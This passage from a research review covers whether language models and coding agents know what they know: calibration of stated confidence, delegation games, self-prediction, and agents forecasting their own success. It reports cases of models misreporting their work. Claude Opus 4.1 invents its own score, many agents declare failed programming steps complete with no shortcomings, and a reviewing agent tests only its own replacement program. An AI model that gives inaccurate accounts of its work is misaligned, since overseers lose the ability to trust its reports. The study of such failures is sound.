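An invented example shows how profit can rise without better forecasts. A model forecasts 90% for most tasks and 70% for the rest. It gives the higher forecast to 80% of the tasks it can solve and 40% of those it can't, so its AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts every offer with a forecast above 50%, it accepts them all and its average profit is zero. If it accepts only offers with a forecast of 90%, it takes 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and its average profit per contract is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 dollars. The forecasts and the AUROC are the same in both cases. In response to its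 failures, the model has only raised the forecast it requires to accept an offer.

Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely followed a threshold of this kind, which could vary with how much money the model had made so far. They used these thresholds to calculate how the models valued money. At the threshold p, a model with wealth w should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w), where u is the value the model places on each amount. For example, set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and let the threshold at zero wealth be 80%. Then 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. By this method, every model was averse to risk at every level of wealth.

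Sonnet 3.5 may have set these thresholds to avoid risk, or it may have discounted its own inflated forecasts without changing the numbers it wrote down. If a model succeeds in only half the tasks for which it states 80%, a threshold of 80% is right for maximizing average profit. Barkan and colleagues favor risk avoidance, partly because the decisions were so consistent with the stated chances, but discounting would produce the same consistency.

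The choice of tasks also makes the profits weaker evidence of self-knowledge. All the models had solved the same group of tasks and failed the other, so a model could tell the groups apart by judging how hard a task looked in general, rather than how hard it would be for that model. As in the first experiment, the models also had to forecast and decide without writing out any reasoning.

### A scored record copied into new sessions

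Someone can copy a record from one session into the next. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four models play a game of 50 four-option questions about common misconceptions. After each question, the model received the correct answer and a score for its stated confidence. The researchers then put a round-by-round record of the game before every question in three new tests, on academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics. The record also included running averages for accuracy and confidence, and remarks such as "You are currently overconfident."

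For a stated confidence of c, the score is 30 × log₂(4c) if the answer is right and 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if it is wrong. A confidence of 25%, the chance level, scores zero in both cases. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The expected score is always highest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time can expect about 19 points per question if it states 70%, 13 if it states 90%, and −14 if it states 99%.

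REHEARSE combines this record with a request to reason step by step before answering. The researchers also tested each part separately.

| Average over four models and three tests | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

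The full method cuts the average ECE by 58%, but most of this reduction comes from reasoning. The record cuts ECE by 10% on its own and by 22% when the model is already reasoning, though in the latter case AUROC falls slightly, from 0.692 to 0.677. As with the contracts, past results mainly helped the models correct their overall confidence rather than tell right answers from wrong ones.

Reasoning lowers ECE partly because it makes the answers more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B got 12.8% of the school mathematics problems right with neither addition and 82.2% with both, and its ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.106.

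Gemma 3 27B's results on trivia give a cleaner test, because its accuracy stayed between 81% and 82% throughout. Its ECE was 0.167 with neither addition, 0.133 with the record, 0.153 with reasoning and 0.075 with both. The record clearly improved calibration, and adding it alone also raised AUROC from 0.579 to 0.689. But a record of overconfidence can worsen calibration in a model that is already well calibrated. On school mathematics, gpt-oss-20b's ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.049 with the record alone.

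A short record was often enough. The researchers varied the length of the game for two of the models, and 10 rounds worked about as well as 50. With 100 rounds, Llama's calibration on academic questions got worse, perhaps because the longer record made the current question less prominent.

Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler scoring rule for the same two models, in which a right answer earns c − 0.25, where c is the stated confidence, and a wrong one loses the same amount. This rule does not reward honesty, although they describe it that way. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score is (2q − 1)(c − 0.25), which rises with c whenever q is above one half. A model that is right 70% of the time would therefore get its highest expected score with a stated confidence of 99%. Records with these scores still worked almost as well, with an average ECE about 0.01 higher.

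The models therefore probably made little use of the scores. They may have relied on the gap between their accuracy and their confidence, or just on the remark that they were overconfident. None of the paper's comparisons uses a false record or another model's record, either of which would help show whether the details matter. A person who read the record could make the same correction, lowering a model's stated confidence by the right amount, so the correction requires no self-knowledge.

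### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) inferred confidence from what models choose to do. He adapted experiments with animals, which can't state a probability but can skip a test they seem unsure about. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 60%.

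Before the game, Ackerman had each model answer all the questions in an ordinary test. In the game, the model sees a constructed record of 50 other questions that it and its teammate have supposedly just answered. The record contains the model's real answers from that test, without results. For the teammate, it contains only results. The model can therefore calculate the teammate's score but not its own.

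Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up the missing results. When Ackerman allowed replies longer than a single letter, its justification for one decision gave its own score as 11 out of 50, and its justifications for others gave 32. Another reply correctly stated that it had no score for itself. Its figures for the teammate were close to the true ones. Ackerman suggests that the model may have adjusted its made-up score to fit the decision it was about to make.

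The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, with and without answer options. The main measure was the correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had got the same question right in the ordinary test. A model might pass on any question that looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as subject, question length and, on the science questions, human ratings of difficulty.

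Many of the models did better than chance, and newer models tended to do better than older ones, but the highest correlation was only 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Some models also returned token probabilities, so Ackerman could measure how uncertain they had been in the ordinary test. The correlation between this uncertainty and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The second measure is fairer to a model that is confidently wrong, because it tests whether the model acted on its confidence.

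Superficial features often predicted the decisions at least as well as these measures. Several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they answered those relatively well. They seem to have followed a general idea of which questions are hard, which was wrong in their own case.

A model's choices also depend on how readily it delegates. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, and some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than either partner would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the experiments, describes the same problem. Eight of 11 models were more accurate on the science questions they chose to answer than on the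 full set, but only two did better on the factual questions they chose to answer than on all of them. Some models failed because they delegated too much or too little, even though their choices partly reflected which questions they could answer correctly.

The game's format also makes the results harder to interpret. The model replies with either the letter of an answer or a letter that means "delegate", so the probability is divided among all these options. On an easy question, one answer takes most of the probability and leaves little for delegating. On a hard one, the probability is spread across several answers, and "delegate" can become the most likely reply. The model would then make sensible choices without assessing its confidence at all. Ackerman therefore tested some of the better models on a version in which they first chose only whether to answer. The correlations weakened but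 mostly remained.

He also compared the game with asking models for their confidence. In most cases, the models' decisions in the game were more closely related to their measured uncertainty, while their stated confidence depended more on how hard the question looked.

### Knowing whether and knowing what

A model can delegate well if it knows whether it is likely to be right, even if it does not know what it would answer. Ackerman compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. He designed a second test, the Second Chance Game, to separate this ability from predicting one's own output. The model sees a question from the ordinary test with its earlier answer removed. It is told that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out which answer it gave, regardless of how confident it was.

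A model may also give a different answer because of the new wording. As a control, Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers after this neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its score is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. Many models scored above zero, but the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

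Ackerman then checked whether models could have achieved this by guessing at random, choosing implausible options or making their choices noisier. He could run all the checks only on models that returned token probabilities. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 passed them on both sets of multiple-choice questions. According to the earlier report, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer to a factual question, it switched to the option it had previously ranked second in 70.8% of cases. Choosing at random among the other three options would pick that option a third of the time.

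Different models did well in the two games. In the earlier report, GPT-4.1 gave the strongest evidence of predicting its own answers but was weaker than GPT-4o at delegating. Grok 3 was among the better models at using its confidence to delegate. When it delegated a factual question, it sometimes added the answer it would have given, which often matched its answer in the ordinary test. But when the Second Chance Game used questions without answer options, Grok 3 changed its answers no more often than after the neutral prompt. Predicting an answer and using that prediction to avoid the answer may therefore be separate skills.

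A model could also succeed in the Second Chance Game without predicting anything specific to itself. It could assume that the earlier answer was the one most models would give, and choose the next most plausible option. Ackerman's checks do not rule this out.

A model's failure to avoid its earlier answer is also hard to interpret. A model should be best able to predict its earlier answer, and so avoid it, when it had been sure of that answer. But Ackerman found that models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure, although the earlier report gives the opposite result. If the later finding is right, models may sometimes have known their earlier answer and repeated it because they still thought it was correct.

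## Agents asked before, during and after a long task

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, known as a tool call, such as a web search or an instruction to run a program. Software carries out the command and adds the output to the context, which the model reads before choosing its next command. The loop ends when the model decides that it has finished. Fixing a bug in a large program can take dozens of tool calls, so researchers can ask the agent at many points whether it expects to succeed.

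### Why long tasks are harder to forecast

Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent must get 50 steps right and gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds in about 60% of runs. At 98% per step, it succeeds in about 36%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so they can succeed more often than this, and a forecast has to account for those repairs.

The context also grows as the agent works. After 40 tool calls it contains 40 commands, their output and the agent's comments on them. A failed test is strong evidence, but a comment that the cause is now clear may be very weak evidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that, unlike tools that verify something, such as running code, tools that gather evidence, such as web search, made agents severely overconfident because the retrieved information is noisy.

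More evidence should spread out an agent's estimates without changing their average. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks. If it can't tell them apart at the start, it should forecast 40% for each. Halfway through, it might have reason to put 50 tasks at 70% and the rest at 10%, which still averages 40%. At the end, a perfect judge would put 40 tasks at 100% and 60 at 0%, which again averages 40%. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and then to 1. If average confidence on a fixed set of tasks rises or falls during the work, the agent must have been miscalibrated at some point.

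### Asking the agent after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. The agent receives the program's files and a description of a fault, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. One task would not run, which left 499.

After each tool call, the researchers told the agent how many of its 70 calls it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the fault with the rest. Once it had submitted its changes, they asked how likely the changes were to have worked. They also told the agent that its estimates mattered more than its success. They asked these questions in the same conversation as the task, so the agent could see the record of its attempt when judging it. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without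 reasoning as two.

All ten models were overconfident, as models had been on the short Python tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. For four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

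The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the work and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, which at first separated the two groups. But confidence on the failed tasks kept rising, and the gap closed. For several Sonnet models, AUROC partly recovered when the last message asked them to reflect on what they had submitted.

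The researchers compared estimates made after the same number of tool calls, carrying forward the last estimate of any agent that had already finished. Pooling estimates from different steps would have been misleading, because the length of a run helps predict its outcome. In the recorded runs analysed in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted success with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86. Barkan and colleagues' AUROC may still partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

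Some of the solutions recorded as failures were probably correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of them. Many of the faulty tests reject correct solutions. This could explain part of the Sonnet pattern, since an agent that has written a correct fix should become more confident even if a faulty test later rejects it.

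### Asking a fresh agent to read the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The average solution in this harder set changes 107 lines across four files. They then started new agents on the same model to estimate the chance of success.

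The first of these agents saw the task and could explore the program's files but not change or run anything. Others read the transcript of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. The last read the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and could explore the patched files.

None of the agents that judged the work had done it themselves. Those that read only the finished patch had no record of the failed tests, abandoned approaches and doubts that a programmer would remember when reviewing their own repair. Those that judged midway had much of that record, but read it as another agent's work. All the judges had the same weights as the worker, so the worker's only advantage over a fresh reader was that its context contained the whole run.

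That advantage can have a drawback. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate patches in the conversation that had produced them and in a new one. Ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the original one and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. The AUROC was lower in the original conversation mainly because models gave incorrect patches higher ratings there. Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect by itself. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also reports better results from review in a fresh session given only the finished work than from repeated review in the original session, although the language of the reviews also differed.

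Kaddour and colleagues' fresh agents were nevertheless far too optimistic. The table shows their average estimates, with those in the "before" column calculated from the reported overconfidence.

| | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
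| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The next table shows how well the estimates separated successes from failures, with the 95% confidence intervals that the researchers reported.

| AUROC | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
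| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than after it, although the later estimates were made with more information. Kaddour and colleagues state this as a finding in their ICLR abstract, but in the preprint they say only that earlier estimates tend to be better. The preprint's wording is safer because the intervals overlap almost completely, and if the two moments were equally good, all three models would score higher before the work by chance about one time in eight. The data show only that reading the finished patch gave no detectable advantage.

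The Brier scores for finished patches were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. If each model had stated its own average success rate every time, the scores would have been 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

SWE-bench Pro has faulty tests too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because their tests reject correct solutions and others because they accept incomplete ones. Even if the tests had wrongly rejected correct solutions on 30 of the 100 tasks, the success rates would be at most 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the average estimates for finished patches, though only slightly for Claude. Wrong labels also pull AUROC towards 0.5, so the judges may have been somewhat better than their scores suggest.

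The success rates are also out of date. OpenAI reports that the best scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An agent that succeeded that often would no longer be overconfident on average if it gave similar estimates for its finished patches.

### From 45% to 82% on a patch that failed

One task asked for a new dark mode option in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before any code existed, the judge gave a 45% chance of success. It wrote that the biggest risk was having to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, without an outside reference.

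The judge of the finished patch gave it an 82% chance of success. It listed what the patch added, including the new option and a check for the right software version, and concluded that the logic seemed sound. The patch failed the tests. The squared error of the estimate had risen from 0.20 to 0.67.

The first judge had to work out what the task would require, so it noticed that the task depended on a fact that might not be in the program's files. The second judge had finished code to read. A guessed name looks the same in a patch as one that somebody looked up, so the code showed no sign of the doubt. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the judge and keeps it from considering how hard the task is.

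The averages give this explanation only limited support. If plausible patches generally raised confidence, the estimates for finished patches should be higher than the forecasts. They were slightly higher for GPT, slightly lower for Claude, and 22 points lower for Gemini, whose forecasts had been close to 100% for every task. Anchoring may still have happened on particular tasks.

### Doubt that does not track failure

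Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The drop brought average confidence closer to the true success rates, and at the 75% mark Claude's average was below its success rate. But average confidence differed by no more than five points between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail.

Claude's confidence fell more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but the estimate of that rise is imprecise because only 22 of its 100 runs succeeded.

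The jump in confidence at the end is just as strange. Claude's judges gave an average chance of success of 17% when three quarters of the work was done, and 61% when given the finished patches from the same runs. The last quarter of the work can't have improved the chance of success in nearly every run, since 73 of the 100 failed. The judges may have been responding to how untidy the text looked, because an unfinished transcript is full of errors and false starts that don't appear in a finished patch.

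### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a second prompt for finished patches. In the ordinary prompt, they asked the agent to review the patch and estimate the probability that it is correct. In the second, they wrote, "Your job is to find problems", and told the agent to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving an estimate.

In one case, a patch for the Open Library website added a missing field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change consistent with similar fields and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and saw that later code would still leave the field out of the result. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

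A prompt like this can help by revealing faults, or it can simply make the agent less confident in every patch. When most patches fail, lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration without any new information. To separate the two effects, the researchers measured how far confidence fell on patches that passed the tests and on patches that failed.

| | Average estimate: ordinary prompt | Bug-finding prompt | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | AUROC: ordinary prompt | Bug-finding prompt |
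|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 61% | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 62% | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 47% | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered all the estimates about equally. It reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but a standard statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced it to 0.01. Stating 35% for every patch would give an ECE of zero, so the correction's low score is not very impressive, but it shows that the improvement required no new information about individual patches.

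For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, as it should if the agents were finding real faults. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so the evidence that the prompt adds information is suggestive at best. The bug-finding agents took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for the ordinary reviewers, and cost more than twice as much, so any gain could come from the longer search rather than the prompt's wording.

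Agents that look for faults can also report ones that don't exist. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Claude Haiku rejected 7.8 percentage points more of the correct programs when given a fuller review prompt than when asked a direct question. For the stronger Claude Opus, the increase was only 1.9 points. A coding agent with the fuller prompt and permission to run programs accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that version.

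### Whether agents favour their own patches

On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches as well as their own, to test whether the judges were overconfident because they favoured their own model's work.

| Average estimate | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT as judge | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini as judge | 91% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that GPT prefers its own patches, by 23 points, and that Gemini prefers the other model's, by 19. A simpler reading is that both judges preferred GPT's patches by about the same amount. Some of that preference was deserved, because GPT's patches passed 35% of the time on the full set of tasks, against 22% for Gemini's. On either reading, the judges were overconfident about the other model's work as well as their own, so favouritism can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

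Kaddour and colleagues varied who had written the patch, but the judge always saw it in a new conversation. They did not test the condition in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias, where the patch was in the judge's own conversation.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The Sonnet agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident as they worked, while the judges in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment became less confident until they saw a finished patch. One difference is that the Sonnet agents were judging work they had just done, so they may have had something like the choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues found for single answers.

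The prompts could also explain the disagreement. Kaddour and colleagues asked their midway judges to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which encourages doubt. Barkan and colleagues reminded the agent how many tool calls it had left, and it usually had plenty. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. Asking the working agent and a fresh reader the same question at the same point in the same run would show how much the role matters, but neither study did this.

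Agents can also lose confidence in their own work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, still far above the success rate. Averaged over models and question sets, the AUROC was no more than 0.60 at the halfway point but reached 0.85 at the end.

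Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Early confidence therefore often referred to a plan that the agent would later drop. On command-line tasks, where a wrong command can leave lasting changes, agents changed direction less often and their confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78.

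Restarting the whole search when an agent finished with low confidence gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dipped.

The final AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. Part of the difference is probably due to the kind of task. A search agent that finds the right person can check the name against every clue in the question, but a coding agent can't see the tests that determine whether it succeeded.

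### Current agents

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as agents controlling a figure in a simulated home. Each model attempted 100 tasks, such as finding bread and eating it. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the figure drop what it was holding. Before, during and after each task, the agent stated which of its goals it would meet or had met, and how confident it was in that judgement. It could read its earlier actions and reports.

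The models at first predicted close to complete success, then lowered their predictions as they worked. All eight estimated their results more accurately after the task than before it, but still overestimated them. The AUROC of their confidence improved less consistently. Between the forecast and the final report, it rose for five models and fell for three.

Judgements of current progress, by contrast, became less accurate late in the task, when some goals had been met and others had not, and overestimated progress by 11 to 22 points. In one run, the figure dropped its bread before eating any. The bread was visible on the floor, but the agent concluded from the figure's empty hand that the meal was over and reported progress with 88% confidence.

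A similar failure occurs in longer programming work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models chains of programming requests, each with a time budget of two to four hours. It did not ask the models for a probability, but it examined what agents wrote when they stopped. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming.

| | Share of all steps that failed | Share that failed after a report of completion with no shortcomings |
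|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

Such a report was therefore somewhat useful from the two Claude models and almost useless from Grok 4.7. Steps rarely failed for lack of time, since only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

Agents usually stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. If an agent has misread the specification, the tests it writes contain the same misreading, so the faulty code passes them. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built software for laying out web pages that passed every public test but got the sizes of certain elements wrong. Two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

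## Models predicting their own answers, compared with other models predicting them

Researchers can score a prediction of what a model will say by running the model. They don't need to know the correct answer, as they would to score a prediction of whether the model will be right, so they can ask about opinions, stories and moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer. They can also have a second model make the same predictions and see whether the first model predicts its own answers any better.

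### Picking out its own continuation

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. They call a model hypothetically consistent if it can predict what its output would be in another context. A model first continued a text from either a recent Wikipedia article or an everyday conversation. In a separate prompt, it saw the same text with five possible continuations and had to pick its own. Three of the others came from other OpenAI models, and one was the original continuation.

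One passage about an old quilt stopped after the word "Other". The article it came from continued with "figures represented on". The largest GPT-3 model in the test, davinci-003, continued with "notable figures whose", and a smaller one with "famous quilts include".

Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better. Davinci-003 picked its own continuation in 26% to 31% of the Wikipedia cases and 30% to 37% of the conversations, depending on the length of the options. GPT-4 picked its own in 18% to 27% of the Wikipedia cases, but reached 59.9% on conversations when the options were six words long.

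GPT-4 may have achieved its best result with little self-prediction. The other three models were much weaker and, unlike GPT-4, were not built for chat, so GPT-4's continuations may have stood out by their style. Each prompt also contained one to ten solved examples, which showed what a correct choice looked like. Chen and colleagues ran these tests between August 2022 and June 2023, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

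### Predicting a property of the answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) removed the list of options and asked for a property of the answer. They didn't ask for the answer itself because a model could ignore the words "What would you say if someone asked you…" and just answer the question. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction for the second character of its response is "u". Other questions were about the first word, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

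The researchers checked each prediction against the answer the model gave in a separate session at temperature 0. The model could not write out any reasoning before predicting. Many prompts begin "Previously, you were asked the following question" and ask about "the response you gave", but the context contains no response, so the model has to predict in these cases too.

Without training, models predicted about as accurately as always guessing the most common result would. This baseline can be high. For example, if a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time.

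Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a question about its behaviour with the true answer. The examples covered six kinds of task, including sentences from Wikipedia and lists of countries. The tests asked about the same properties but used six other kinds of task, including lists of animals and the exam questions of MMLU. For instance, a model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia continuations had to predict the second character of its continuation of a list of animals.

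GPT-4o's accuracy on the new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain may come from better compliance rather than better prediction, because untrained models refused about half the forecasting questions or answered them in the wrong format, and the researchers counted those replies as errors.

### A rival trained on the same examples

A model might learn to predict its own behaviour just by finding patterns in the 30,000 examples, as an outsider could. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then gave both models the new tasks.

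| Model to be predicted | Its own accuracy | Rival | Rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | GPT-4o | 36.2% |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers more accurately than Llama predicted them, so the advantage of self-prediction can't come from one model being better at the task. GPT-3.5 was an exception, predicting its own answers only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than other models did.

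A lack of data didn't seem to explain the other models' lower accuracy. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. The paper doesn't explain why this is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, but both figures are far below Llama's 48.5% accuracy in predicting itself.

The models trained to predict another model had one handicap. Their training questions had the same wording as those used to train the other model to predict itself, so GPT-4o had to learn to give Llama's answers to questions that began "Suppose you were asked…". Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to be enough for this, and early experiments supported that expectation.

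### Predicting how often, and predicting a change

The training examples contained only the model's answers at temperature 0, so they did not show how its answers vary. If a model still predicts this variation correctly, the information must come from a source other than those examples.

Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. The second character is "a" in 70% of runs and "e" in 30%, so a good forecaster of that character should give "a" and "e" in those proportions. Binder and colleagues call this calibration, although it concerns how often the model gives an answer rather than whether the answer is right. They sampled 20 answers and 20 forecasts for each prompt and measured the average gap between the two sets of frequencies.

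For the second character of Llama's answers on lists of animals, the gap was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after it, but it was still 21.3 when the training was on the other model's behaviour. GPT-4o showed the advantage on several properties, but for Llama it was unclear on two of the four properties examined. In the SelfReflect experiment, most of the untrained models described the range of their answers badly, though they had to describe it fully in words, which is harder than predicting one character.

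In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's behaviour after teaching it to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had partly changed with its behaviour, as expected if both depend on the same weights.

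Binder and colleagues did not test another model in this second experiment, though they consider it unlikely that one could have worked out the change from the 1,000 answers. The model's self-predictions were also fragile. In early trials, using more than 1,000 answers made it lose the ability to predict itself.

### Where self-prediction failed

The trained models succeeded mainly with properties of the first few characters or words, and even GPT-4o failed to beat the baseline on the third word. In earlier trials, most models also failed to predict:

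- the name of the main character in a story they would write
- whether their review of a film would be positive
- how long their response would be
- whether their answer to a question would be correct.

The last failure is directly relevant to stated confidence. A model can predict the second character of its answer by working out the answer, but to predict whether the answer is correct, it also has to judge the answer.

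Binder and colleagues suggest that the successful forecasts come from self-simulation, in which the model internally computes how it would continue "Near the summits of Mount" and then takes the second character of the result. It can do this for one word while producing a single token, but not for a 500-word story, where each word depends on the ones before it. This would explain the pattern of successes and failures, though the researchers did not examine the models' internal computations to check.

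A model can also learn to predict its own behaviour without doing so better than another model. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's changes slightly better, with 76.5% accuracy. The training did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. It raised GPT-4o's score on a test of predicting its own tokens from 26% to 41%, but did not consistently improve its scores on the other tests in the set.

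### The argument for privileged access

The inference from these results to privileged access can be laid out in five steps, with Llama as the model to be predicted.

1. Llama and GPT-4o trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour.
2. GPT-4o is at least as good as Llama at learning from examples and applying what it has learned.
3. If Llama's forecasts depended only on what the examples reveal, GPT-4o would therefore forecast Llama's behaviour about as well.
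4. GPT-4o forecasts it much less well.
5. Llama's forecasts therefore depend on information about Llama that the examples do not contain.

The comparison in both directions supports the second step, as does the finding that more examples did not help. Another possible explanation is that Llama already knew facts about itself from its original training, such as descriptions of how Llama models behave. Binder and colleagues reply that it would then have predicted itself well before the fine-tuning, which it did not. The refusals weaken this reply a little, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge.

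The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's definition of introspection, which requires a model to report a fact that a stronger model couldn't report even with all the first model's training data. GPT-4o had 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour but not the text that Llama learned from. Binder and colleagues assume that the examples are about as useful as that text for predicting Llama's behaviour. If they are not, Llama's advantage may come from facts that an outsider could have worked out from Llama's full training data.

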